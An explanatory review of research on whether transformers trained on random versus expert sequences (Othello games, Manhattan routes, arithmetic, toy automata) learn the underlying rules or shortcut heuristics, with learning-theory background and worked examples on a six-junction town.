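# How training data coverage affects whether sequence models learn rules or heuristics

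## Sequence models, state spaces and the difference between a rule and a heuristic

A sequence model is a computer program that learns from example sequences to predict the next item from the items before it. The items may be words, digits, chess moves or the turns of a drive across a city. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, are the best-known example. A model trained on chess moves or driving turns sees only those sequences, without the rules of chess or a street map. If it almost always predicts legal moves, it may have learned the procedure that produced the data, or it may rely on regularities that happen to hold in the training examples but fail elsewhere. A growing number of experiments test which of the two a model learns and how much this depends on the choice of training sequences.

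### Predicting the next item

During training, a program gives the model the beginning of a sequence, and the model returns a probability for each item that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the item that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over the data. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model computes them, so two models that work very differently can have the same score.

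Most of the experiments use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers. The model turns each item into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the item's position. In each layer, a step called attention mixes into each vector a weighted sum of the earlier ones, with more weight on those that match it closely. A small network then reworks each vector separately. The last layer produces the probabilities. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and researchers search them for traces of a board or a map. Many of the models are small and of the GPT-2 type, which OpenAI published in 2019. Researchers often train them from scratch because they need to know exactly what the training data contained.

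### States, transitions and a town of six junctions

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, it consists of the position of each piece, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has moved. A transition is a step from one state to another, caused by one move, instruction or symbol. The state space is the set of all states that the rules allow.

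*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents such a domain as a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a function that gives the next state for each combination of state and item. Illegal items lead to a reject state, and a sequence is valid if it never ends up there. The function determines when a step is possible and what the step changes, and *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests these two kinds of information separately. The model's training data contain the items but neither kind of information, so the model has to work out the state if the next item depends on it.

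A small invented town makes this concrete. It has six junctions and seven two-way streets, with north at the top.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4 --- 5 --- 6
```

Each training sequence gives a start, a destination, the directions of the drive and an end marker. A state is the current junction paired with the destination. There are 36 states, and in six of them the current junction is the destination. The street map allows a total of 70 different steps from the other 30 states.

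The training data contain one shortest route for each of the 30 pairs of start and destination. When routes are equally short, the driver changes rows last, so the route from 1 to 6 is East, East, South.

### Two predictors that agree on every training route

Training on these routes could have produced either of two programs. The map predictor follows the directions so far along the streets to find the current junction, then outputs the next direction of the usual route from there to the destination. The count predictor works out the usual route from the start once, counts the directions already in the sequence, ignoring what they are, and outputs the next direction on that route.

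The two programs give identical answers on all 30 training routes. Holding out some of the data, the standard precaution, would not distinguish them either. If training had left out five of the 30 pairs, both programs would still produce the right routes for those five, because neither relies on memorized routes.

Now a driver sets out from 1 to 3 and finds the street to junction 2 closed. The only way out is south.

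| Directions so far | Junction reached | Map predictor | Count predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | East | East |
| South (forced) | 4 | East | East |
| South, East | 5 | East | end marker |

The count predictor ends the drive at junction 5, two streets short of the destination, while the map predictor continues with East and North and reaches it.

Right after the detour the two still agree, so a tester who checked only the next direction would have noticed nothing. Vafa and colleagues make this point more generally. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result on automata, any two distinct states (of an automaton with no redundant ones) have some continuation that is valid from one but not the other, but the shortest such continuation may be long. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column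 the same probability has no information about the board, yet it offers a legal move in more than 99% of states if the columns are 1,000 discs high.

The map predictor is a rule for this town, meaning a procedure that gives the right answer over the whole state space, including parts absent from training. The count predictor is a heuristic, or shortcut, which gives the right answer on a limited part of the state space and fails elsewhere. A rule doesn't have to be elegant, so a complete table of the right step for every state would also count as one.

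Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a source that produces cases training rarely or never contained. The held-back pairs were in-distribution, while the detour was out-of-distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a strategy that works on in-distribution data but fails on out-of-distribution data. In its toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify by location. Shape and location fitted the training pictures equally well, so only pictures with the objects moved could show which one the network used.

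To separate the two predictors, the training data needed routes on which the driver leaves the usual route and then carries on, so that the number of directions no longer determines the junction. The detour is one such route. At its third direction the count predictor predicts the end marker, and the penalty is large. A route can also separate them without being longer than the usual one. Going from 1 to 6 by South, East, East is just as short, but at junction 5 the count predictor outputs South, where there is no street. More copies of the same thirty routes, even a million, would not separate the predictors.

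Even when the training data can distinguish two predictors, training may not produce the better one. A model can memorize a single unusual route as an exception and keep counting on all the others. With thousands of different detours, following the map becomes a simpler way to fit the data than memorizing every exception, but experiments are needed to determine whether training finds that solution.

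### What coverage can mean

Coverage is how much of the state space, its transitions and their combinations appears in the training data, and how often. No single figure captures all of this. In the town, the training routes visit all 36 states and use every street in both directions, so coverage is complete by either measure. Yet the routes contain only 30 of the 70 legal steps, never more than one from any state, because the driver always takes the usual route. For this reason, Long and colleagues count state-action pairs, and they keep this count ("breadth") separate from sequence length and the number of action types.

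Training data can also have combination gaps, where the parts of a case each occur in training but rarely or never together. In the town, for example, some routes turn south at junction 1 and some go from 1 to 3, but none does both. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measure such gaps for chains of text operations like sorting and filtering. They compare how often each operation appears in each position, and next to every other operation, in the training and test chains. This measures the gap by degree, whereas earlier work mostly checked only whether a combination occurred. They also warn that a chain missing from training can be equivalent to one the model has seen. Sorting a word's letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting, so a model that has learned one chain can already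 produce the right output for the other.

Coverage also depends on length, or depth, which is the number of steps in a sequence. No training route in the town has more than three directions, while the detour from 1 to 3 takes four. A model could fail on the detour simply because it has never had to place an end marker so late, even if it tracks junctions well.

Frequency matters for all of these. A case that occurs once in a billion items is present in the data, but a model may learn very little from it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) build this into a formal definition of coverage in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Two fragments of input are interchangeable if the data show them leading to the same result in at least *k* shared contexts, and an input is covered if it can be reached from observed inputs by exchanging such fragments. A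 rare combination may be covered when *k* is one but not when *k* is higher. They therefore regard rare combinations as in-distribution by the usual definition but uncovered in practice. Coverage in this sense depends only on the data set, not on the model trained on it.

### Random data, expert data and the amount of either

Random data are sequences made by choosing legal steps at random. Expert data, such as tournament games or shortest routes, come from people or programs that pursue a goal well. Random data are broad because a random driver in the six-junction town will eventually take every street from every junction, in every order.

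They are not uniform, though. On a long random drive, the number of visits to a junction is proportional to the number of streets that meet there, so junctions 2 and 5 each get 3/14 of the visits (21%) and each corner gets 2/14 (14%). Routes also differ in probability. A given two-street drive from junction 1 has a probability of 1/6 if it goes through junction 2 and 1/4 if it goes through junction 4, because fewer streets meet at junction 4.

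In a real game the imbalance is far greater. With twenty legal moves at every turn, a given sequence of four moves occurs on average once in 160,000 random games, and a given sequence of six once in 64 million. Random play often reaches positions that many different move orders lead to, but it hardly ever reaches those that require a long string of particular choices, even though experts may reach some of them every day. A random dataset of any size that one can generate therefore does not include everything in expert data.

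Expert data have a different gap, because they leave out legal but bad steps as well as illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that ordinary next-item training on strong chess games therefore gives a model no way to tell an illegal move from a poor one.

The amount of data differs from its spread. A million copies of thirty routes are a lot of data with very little spread. The two tend to rise together because random sequences are easy to generate and expert ones are scarce, so a comparison between a large random set and a small expert set cannot show whether amount or spread made the difference. Long and colleagues separate the two by fixing the number of training steps and varying the number of distinct source examples from 50 to 1,600, so that more sources mean fewer repetitions of each.

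### How researchers tell a rule from a heuristic

The most direct way to tell a rule from a heuristic is to test the model on out-of-distribution cases. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it selects a valid next item after every valid sequence that can continue. Passing tests cannot prove soundness, but one counterexample disproves it, so they search for sequences that provoke an error instead of sampling typical ones. Behavioural tests do not reveal the cause of a wrong answer, because a model that tracks the state imperfectly can make the same mistake as one that never tracks it.

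Another way is to examine the model's internal mechanism. A model that works like the map predictor should represent the current junction somewhere in its activations. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as the junction or the board position from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the model may contain a world model, an internal representation of the states and transitions of its domain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set two conditions on this inference. The probe must be simple, because a complex one may compute the property itself, and an equally simple probe must fail on the raw input, because otherwise the model has added nothing. They also argue that perfect accuracy does not imply a world model, since a lookup table can predict every board position in tic-tac-toe.

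A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. To test this, researchers alter the activations to encode a different junction and check whether the predicted direction changes to match. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence and note that little of it exists.

A more recent method is to retrain the model on a little new data and see how it extrapolates. Vafa, Chang and colleagues call this an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). In the town, researchers could give the model a handful of partial drives, each labelled by whether the junction it reaches has a bakery, and then ask about other drives. A model organised around junctions will give the same answer for any two drives that end at the same place. If the researchers repeat the test with the bakeries in different places, it will sometimes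 give different answers for drives that end at different junctions. A model organised around counting will tend to give the same answer for drives with the same number of directions. The method needs no access to activations, and it tests what the model relies on when the task changes, which a probe of its activations cannot show.

### The claim under test

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) state the common hypothesis in terms of prediction error. A model may need a world model to keep its error low on exploratory data such as random walks, but heuristics that link contexts to solutions can be enough on goal-directed data. Van Duijn and colleagues offer the same explanation for a well-known pair of results from 2024, in which models trained on random Othello games and random drives through Manhattan handled detours much better than models trained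 on championship games and shortest routes. They argue that random play probably covers the whole state space, whereas human play stays in a small part of it.

In short, the claim is that models learn rules from broad random data and heuristics from narrow expert data. It would count against the claim if models trained on broad random data still used heuristics, or if models trained on narrow data learned the rule. The claim also does not separate the differences between random and expert data, such as which transitions they include and how much data there is.

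Researchers can vary separate aspects of training data coverage in four domains. In games, they can keep the rules fixed and change who plays, and street navigation works the same way. In arithmetic, they can remove a chosen block from the grid of number pairs or change how often carrying occurs. In program execution, they can set the number of steps and the variety of states independently, and in grammar, they can choose which kinds of sentence a model encounters.

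## What theory says the training data must contain

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of how a learner can identify the source of example sequences, which he called identification in the limit. The source is an unknown language, which here means any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all valid drives through a town. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. It receives strings from the true language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the true language, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

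### Valid examples alone leave the rule open

Gold proved that no learner can succeed on all regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata describe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, retell the proof with sets of integers, and this is a slightly simpler version. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for every starting point, the set of integers from there upward. An adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually name "0 and up", because otherwise the adversary could continue forever and the learner would fail on that language. The adversary then presents −1 and continues counting upward until the learner names "−1 and up", then does the same with −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the learner has named a wrong one infinitely often.

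Learning from valid strings alone is difficult because some candidate languages contain others. If a learner settles on a language that is too large, no valid string will contradict it. Adding invalid strings, labelled as such, solves this problem. The learner can then go through its list and choose the first candidate that fits every label so far, and each wrong candidate will eventually conflict with a label.

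Sequence models normally train only on valid sequences, which is the harder of Gold's two cases. They have one advantage over Gold's learner in that their training sequences come from a probability distribution rather than an adversary. A step that never occurs in a thousand visits to a state is therefore probably illegal. That inference is fairly safe for random data but not for expert data, which also leave out legal moves that are bad.

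### A finite sample that identifies an automaton

A finite sample can be enough when the examples are labelled. In 1992 José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that constructs a finite automaton from valid and invalid strings. They also defined a characteristic sample, a set of strings that guarantees RPNI will recover the right automaton, even if the data contain other correctly labelled strings. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) gives the exact conditions.

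The top row of the six-junction town is a convenient test case.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
```

A drive is valid if it starts at junction 1 and never leaves the row. The automaton has three states, one for each junction, plus the reject state. The shortest drives to the three junctions are the empty drive, E, and EE. Extending each by one legal step adds EW and EEW. Together, these five drives use every street in both directions.

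The first condition for a characteristic sample is that all five appear among the valid examples. (In a language where a drive could be incomplete, it would be enough for a longer valid example to begin with it.) The second condition concerns any two drives that end at different junctions, where the first is one of the three shortest drives and the second is any of the five. The sample must contain some continuation that is valid after one and invalid after the other. These ten strings meet both conditions:

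- valid: the empty drive, E, EE, EW, EEW, EEWE, EEWW
- invalid: W, EEE, EWW

| Drives to tell apart | Junctions reached | Continuation | Valid example | Invalid example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, E | 1, 2 | W | EW | W |
| empty, EE | 1, 3 | W | EEW | W |
| empty, EEW | 1, 2 | W | EEWW | W |
| E, EE | 2, 3 | E | EE | EEE |
| E, EW | 2, 1 | W | EW | EWW |
| EE, EW | 3, 1 | W | EEW | EWW |
| EE, EEW | 3, 2 | E | EEWE | EEE |

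RPNI begins with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of a valid example, seven states here. It then tries to merge states in a fixed order, shortest strings first, as *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes. It keeps a merge if the resulting automaton still rejects all the invalid examples. If a merged state has two successors for the same direction, RPNI merges those too.

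In the example, RPNI can't merge E with the start, because the automaton would then accept EEE. Merging EE with the start would make W valid, and merging EE with E would again allow EEE. Merging EW with the start causes no conflict, so RPNI keeps that merge. It can't then merge EEW with the start, because the sample contains EEWW and the merge would make a step west valid at junction 1. Merging EEW with E works, and the remaining states merge into existing ones. The result is the correct three-junction row.

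Without EEWW, the other nine strings still cover every junction and every street in both directions. But when RPNI tests merging EEW with the start, no remaining string contradicts the merge, so RPNI keeps it. The resulting automaton has three states and the same legal directions at each junction, but going west from junction 3 leads straight to junction 1. It agrees with all nine strings, yet it rejects the valid drive EEWW and accepts EEWEE, which runs off the eastern end of the row.

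The training data must include every transition, and the sequences must continue long enough after each one to show which state it led to. Tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem use the same idea to check a trained model.

### How large the sample is, and whether random data contain it

Parekh and Honavar show that every automaton with *N* states has a characteristic sample with no string longer than 2*N* − 1 and a number of strings that grows no faster than *N*². This sample is small for a row of junctions, but for chess *N* alone is larger than any training set. The bound assumes, however, that the learner treats every state as unrelated. A learner that represents the board square by square may need far less data, because it can apply what it learns about a rook in one position to millions of others. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network does this.

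Random sampling will eventually produce any characteristic sample whose strings all have some chance of occurring. A string with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of still being missing after *n* draws. A random driver making four legal moves on the row takes EEWW one time in four. If a six-move opening occurs once in 64 million random games, a sample needs about 190 million games to have a 95% chance of including it.

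Parekh and Honavar review earlier results that show limits to learning from random samples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that an efficient algorithm for learning automata from arbitrary random draws would also break the RSA cryptosystem. In 1992 Kevin Lang found that randomly generated automata can be learned approximately from a sparse uniform sample of strings, but exact identification failed even in the average case. Parekh and Honavar's own positive result uses a special distribution based on the computer programs that can produce a string from a description of the target automaton. The shorter the program, the more likely the string. Sampling this way is more like a teacher picking representative examples than like random play.

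### Producing valid strings is an easier problem

A sequence model only has to continue sequences correctly, not name the language it learned from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this much easier task using a version of Gold's game in which the learner outputs a new string after each example instead of naming a candidate language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and unseen. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, using only valid examples.

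For example, the true set might be all the integers or only those from −5 upward. A learner that always outputs a number one larger than any it has seen is right every time in both cases, even though it never finds out which set is the true one.

With other lists, a learner that generates from the first candidate that fits can get stuck on a language that is too large, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by moving toward smaller languages. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes it, after *n* examples the algorithm forms a sequence of candidates that fit the data, each contained in all those before it. It then outputs an unseen string from the last candidate whose position in the original list is at most *n*. After enough examples, the true language is always in the sequence and every later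 candidate is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

The algorithm may lose breadth and end up generating from an ever narrower part of the language. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that training on samples can at best produce a sound model, meaning one that gives only valid continuations, and not one that also gives all of them. A model that plays only legal moves may therefore have no procedure for determining all the legal moves. In practice, testers also choose the positions, which makes the task harder than generating any valid string. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a version in which the adversary supplies a prompt that the learner must complete.

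A guarantee "in the limit", however, doesn't bound how many examples the learner needs. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, point out that generation does have a bound when the list of candidate languages is finite. The number of distinct strings required depends only on the list, not on the true language or the order of the examples. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If one candidate contains all strings and the other contains all even-length strings, an adversary can present only even-length strings for as long as it likes. For infinite lists, the generation theorem gives no sample size that could be compared with a real dataset. It also assumes that the learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate, which a network being trained can't do.

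### The shortest program that fits

No finite set of valid examples eliminates every wrong rule, so what a model learns also depends on which of the remaining rules training favours. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose that transformers favour short programs in a language suited to their design. The language, RASP-L, has no loops or branches, and each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can compare two positions in a sequence or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions.

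They conjecture that a transformer that has learned a task almost perfectly on short sequences is likely to succeed on longer ones under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, and a simple RASP-L program for the task must exist. The training data must also be diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on the training distribution but fails outside it. The coverage needed therefore depends on the learner, because the data must contradict every shortcut that is shorter than the rule in RASP-L, but not the longer ones. In the town, the thirty usual routes would fail the diversity condition if counting directions took a shorter program than following the map.

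In one counting task, the model reads two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write out 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of every length up to 50, it counted almost perfectly at length 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, it didn't generalise to other lengths at all. With a single length, stopping after a fixed number of items fits the data just as well as stopping at the second number in the prompt.

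When two randomly chosen numbers are added, a carry seldom passes through many digits. Zhou and colleagues made all carry lengths equally common and labelled the digit positions. The model then learned to add numbers longer than those in training, even when the carry ran through every digit. Before this change, it failed on such sums when it had to write the answer in the usual order, most significant digit first.

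The conjecture is hard to use for prediction because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. Zhou and colleagues concede that they therefore can't determine in advance what kind of diversity a task requires, and in most of their experiments they simply widened the range of lengths. The diversity condition is also hard to refute, since any failure can be blamed on an unnoticed shortcut in the data.

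The conjecture also describes only behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights implement the short program. The architecture also affects what a model can learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that a transformer that repeats its layers more times for longer problems generalises better on addition, parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) and copying.

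### When part of the input space is missing

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) give a more exact account of which solution a network learns when the inputs are yes-or-no values. Each input is +1 or −1, and any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of them. The degree of a product is the number of inputs multiplied together in it. If training never includes some combinations of inputs, many functions fit the data, and they predict that the network learns the one that puts the least weight on high-degree products.

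Their example is a majority vote by three voters. The true function has degree three:

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃) / 2

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) is zero in every training case, and adding any multiple of it changes nothing there. Adding *x*₃/2 times this expression cancels the triple product and leaves a function of degree two:

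(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃) / 2

This function gives the right answer in all six training cases. If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes +1, it gives +1, even though the majority voted −1. If all three vote −1, it gives −3, which has the right sign but isn't a possible result of the vote.

Abbe and colleagues prove that training leads to the lowest-degree solution in some simplified networks. They prove this for the random features model, in which only the last layer learns, when the function depends on a few of very many inputs. They also prove it for certain linear networks when one input never changes. For transformers, the evidence is experimental. In one test with fifteen inputs, the target was the product of two of them, and the training data left out every case in which both were −1. The transformer learned a function close to their sum minus one, which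 gives −3 in the missing cases instead of the correct +1.

The lowest-degree solution ignores any input that has the same value throughout training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) applies this to longer sequences by treating the extra positions of a long input as inputs that were constant during training. The lowest-degree solution then ignores those positions, so it fails on any task that depends on them.

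But Zhou and colleagues found a case where a transformer doesn't learn the lowest-degree solution. The task was to report whether all of twenty bits were 1, and the last five were always 1 in training. The lowest-degree solution would ignore those five, but the transformer got every test case right, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. An attention layer can search the whole input for a 0 in a single step, and restricting the search to the first fifteen positions would add complexity. Missing coverage did no harm here because the rule was simpler for this architecture than the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues add that the result doesn't hold for a plain multilayer network. Their transformer reads from left to right, whereas the one in Abbe and colleagues' main experiments reads in both directions. Abbe and colleagues report that the low-degree preference can fade with left-to-right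 attention.

### Variety raises the cost of memorising

A model can also fit its data by storing cases. Suppose the rule has a fixed complexity *C*, storing *M* different cases has complexity *Mc*, and memorising predicts each training example slightly better than the rule, by *d*. After *n* examples, a learner that minimises the sum of error and complexity will choose the rule as long as *nd* is less than *Mc* − *C*. The learner is therefore more likely to choose the rule when the examples cover more different cases and repeat each one less often.

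Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied such a change in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each training sequence consisted of pairs *x* and *y*, where *y* was a weighted sum of the entries of *x* plus noise. Each sequence used one hidden set of weights, drawn from a fixed pool. A memorising predictor averages the sets in the pool according to how well they fit the pairs seen so far. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the weights directly from the pairs, so it also works for weights outside the pool.

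Transformers trained on a small pool of weight sets behaved like the memorising predictor and failed on new weights. Above a threshold of roughly 2¹⁴ weight sets in the main setting, they behaved like ridge regression and handled new weights. The memorising predictor is optimal for the training distribution even above the threshold, so fit to the training data alone can't explain the change.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain whether a transformer memorises or generalises as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They model its predictions as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a general one. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the data so far and how complex it is. The weighted average closely matched transformers' predictions throughout training, on regression and on other tasks. The model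 also accounts for transformers that first generalise and then memorise as training continues, and it predicts that this reversal takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows. Researchers must know both candidate predictors before they can use the method. A statistician can write them down for regression, but nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts available in chess.

Tasks that combine several steps can also require many varied training examples. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang et al.) analyses tasks in which the result of one lookup feeds into a second. It reports that a learner relying on interchangeable fragments needs a number of training examples that grows at least quadratically with the number of distinct items, and that making the model twenty times larger did not reduce this requirement.

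### One dataset, different outcomes

RPNI checks every merge against every invalid example, so a single string can change its answer. Training a network instead lowers an average penalty in small steps. A case that occurs once in a million predictions and incurs a penalty of 10 adds only 0.00001 to that average, and training may stop before the network gets it right. Training settings also affect what the network learns. For instance, Abbe and colleagues report that very large learning rates weaken the preference for low-degree functions.

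Even with the same settings, the result can depend on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity by writing down the running result after each 1, with twenty runs for each maximum training length. Only some runs were perfect on 50-bit strings when the training strings had up to 30 bits, but all twenty were when the maximum was 40. A theory that considers only the task, the architecture and the training distribution makes the same prediction for all twenty runs, so it is wrong about some of the runs with a maximum of 30.

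## Othello and street navigation: the same rules with different training sequences

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained sequence models on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The training sequences give only the square of each move, so to work out the legal moves, a model needs to track the colour of every disc, which may change many times in a game.

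### Human games and random games

Li and colleagues trained one eight-layer transformer on about 112,000 tournament games and another with the same architecture on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave each model the beginnings of games it hadn't seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the model trained on tournament games, 0.01% for the model trained on random games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

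The second model might have memorised its games. To check, Li and colleagues made a new training set of 20 million random games. Othello has four possible first moves, and they excluded all games starting with one of these moves, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, even though the model had seen none of the test sequences, so memorised sequences can't explain the result. But as Li and colleagues note, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may still include many of the positions that follow the missing opening.

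The gap between 5.17% and 0.01% is also hard to interpret because the experiment changed more than the source of the training games. The random set had about 180 times as many games as the tournament set, and each model was tested on new games from the same source as its training data.

### Comparing two histories

A legal next move is weak evidence that a model tracks the state, as the disc-dropping game with 1,000 rows showed. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations after two different histories. They count a continuation as accepted if the model assigns every item in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

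If two histories lead to different states, many continuations are valid after both and so do not distinguish the states. The informative continuations are valid after one history but become invalid after the other only at their last item. Vafa and colleagues call the set of these continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For one pair of positions in the disc game, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the positions.

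They use three measures:

- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- Distinction recall uses two histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second.
- Distinction precision is the share of the differences the model makes between the two histories that are real.

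A predictor that gives all seven columns the same probability accepts every continuation after every history, so its distinction recall is zero.

The six-junction town shows how a model can fail compression.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4 --- 5 --- 6
```

One driver is going from junction 3 to junction 4 and has driven West. Another is going from 1 to 4 and has driven East. Both are now at junction 2 with the same destination, so they are in the same state. The map predictor continues both drives with West, then South. The count predictor does the same for the first driver but ends the second drive at once, because the usual route from 1 to 4 is only one direction long.

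### Three kinds of route through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. For the first dataset, they computed the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. For the second, "noisy shortest paths", they recomputed the routes under 50 different sets of random traffic delays. The third consisted of random walks, which start at a random intersection, take between 3 and 100 random steps, and use the final intersection as the destination. Every sequence gives the start, the destination and the directions.

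They trained a small and a large transformer on each dataset and analysed whichever predicted held-out routes better.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Model weights | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next direction | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
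| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well by the usual standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The difference between the models showed only in longer continuations.

The Othello models from 2022 differed even more. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The model trained on tournament games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Its compression score means that it almost never treated two move orders that led to the same board as equivalent.

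### Detours

The detour test measures whether this matters in practice. The model generates a route one direction at a time, always choosing the most probable direction. At each step, with a fixed probability, the tester replaces that choice with a random legal direction that keeps the destination reachable. In Othello, the tester replaces moves in the same way. The table gives the share of routes or games that remained valid.

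| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Tournament Othello | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Random Othello | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | – |

In a harsher version, the tester substitutes the legal step to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The random-walk model produced valid routes 51% of the time at a detour rate of 75%, while the Othello model trained on random games still completed 97% of games at a detour rate of 50%.

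The expert-trained models are fragile even at a 1% detour rate. A shortest route has about 39 directions on average, so about 68% of routes would have no detour. With random detours 69% of routes stayed valid, and with the harsher ones 66% did, so a single detour seems to have made nearly every affected route invalid. The tournament Othello model did slightly better. About 55% of 60-move games would have no detour, and 66% to 70% stayed valid, so it completed perhaps a quarter to a third of the games with detours. Its perfect score without detours means little, because a model that always plays its top-ranked move repeats the same game from the same opening.

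### Illegal steps and unwise ones

A model trained on efficient routes learns to give legal but roundabout directions almost no probability. The distinction measures count these directions as rejected, just like directions along streets that don't exist.

This penalises even a predictor with a perfect map. Suppose two drivers are going from 1 to 3, and one has driven East to junction 2 and the other South to junction 4. The first driver's boundary contains four continuations of at most two items: West; South; East, South; and East, end marker. The map predictor accepts only the last, because it takes only the usual route, so its distinction recall up to this length is 0.25. The predictor can also lose precision. If two drivers at junction 2 are heading for 4 and 6, it accepts West only for the driver heading for 4, although West is legal for both.

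A low distinction score therefore doesn't prove that an expert-trained model has no map. Compression and the detour test are fairer tests, because the map predictor bases its choice only on the junction and the destination and would pass both perfectly. The compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05 and the failures after a single detour are the strongest evidence that the two models trained on efficient routes have no map.

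The choice of threshold matters too. Vafa and colleagues repeated the route tests with smaller samples and other thresholds.

| Threshold | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

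At the lowest threshold, the models accept almost anything, so compression scores look good but the random-walk model's recall falls sharply. No threshold gives the shortest-path model good scores on both measures. The random-walk model comes fairly close at 0.01%, so the finding that it fails compression half the time depends partly on the conventional threshold of 1%.

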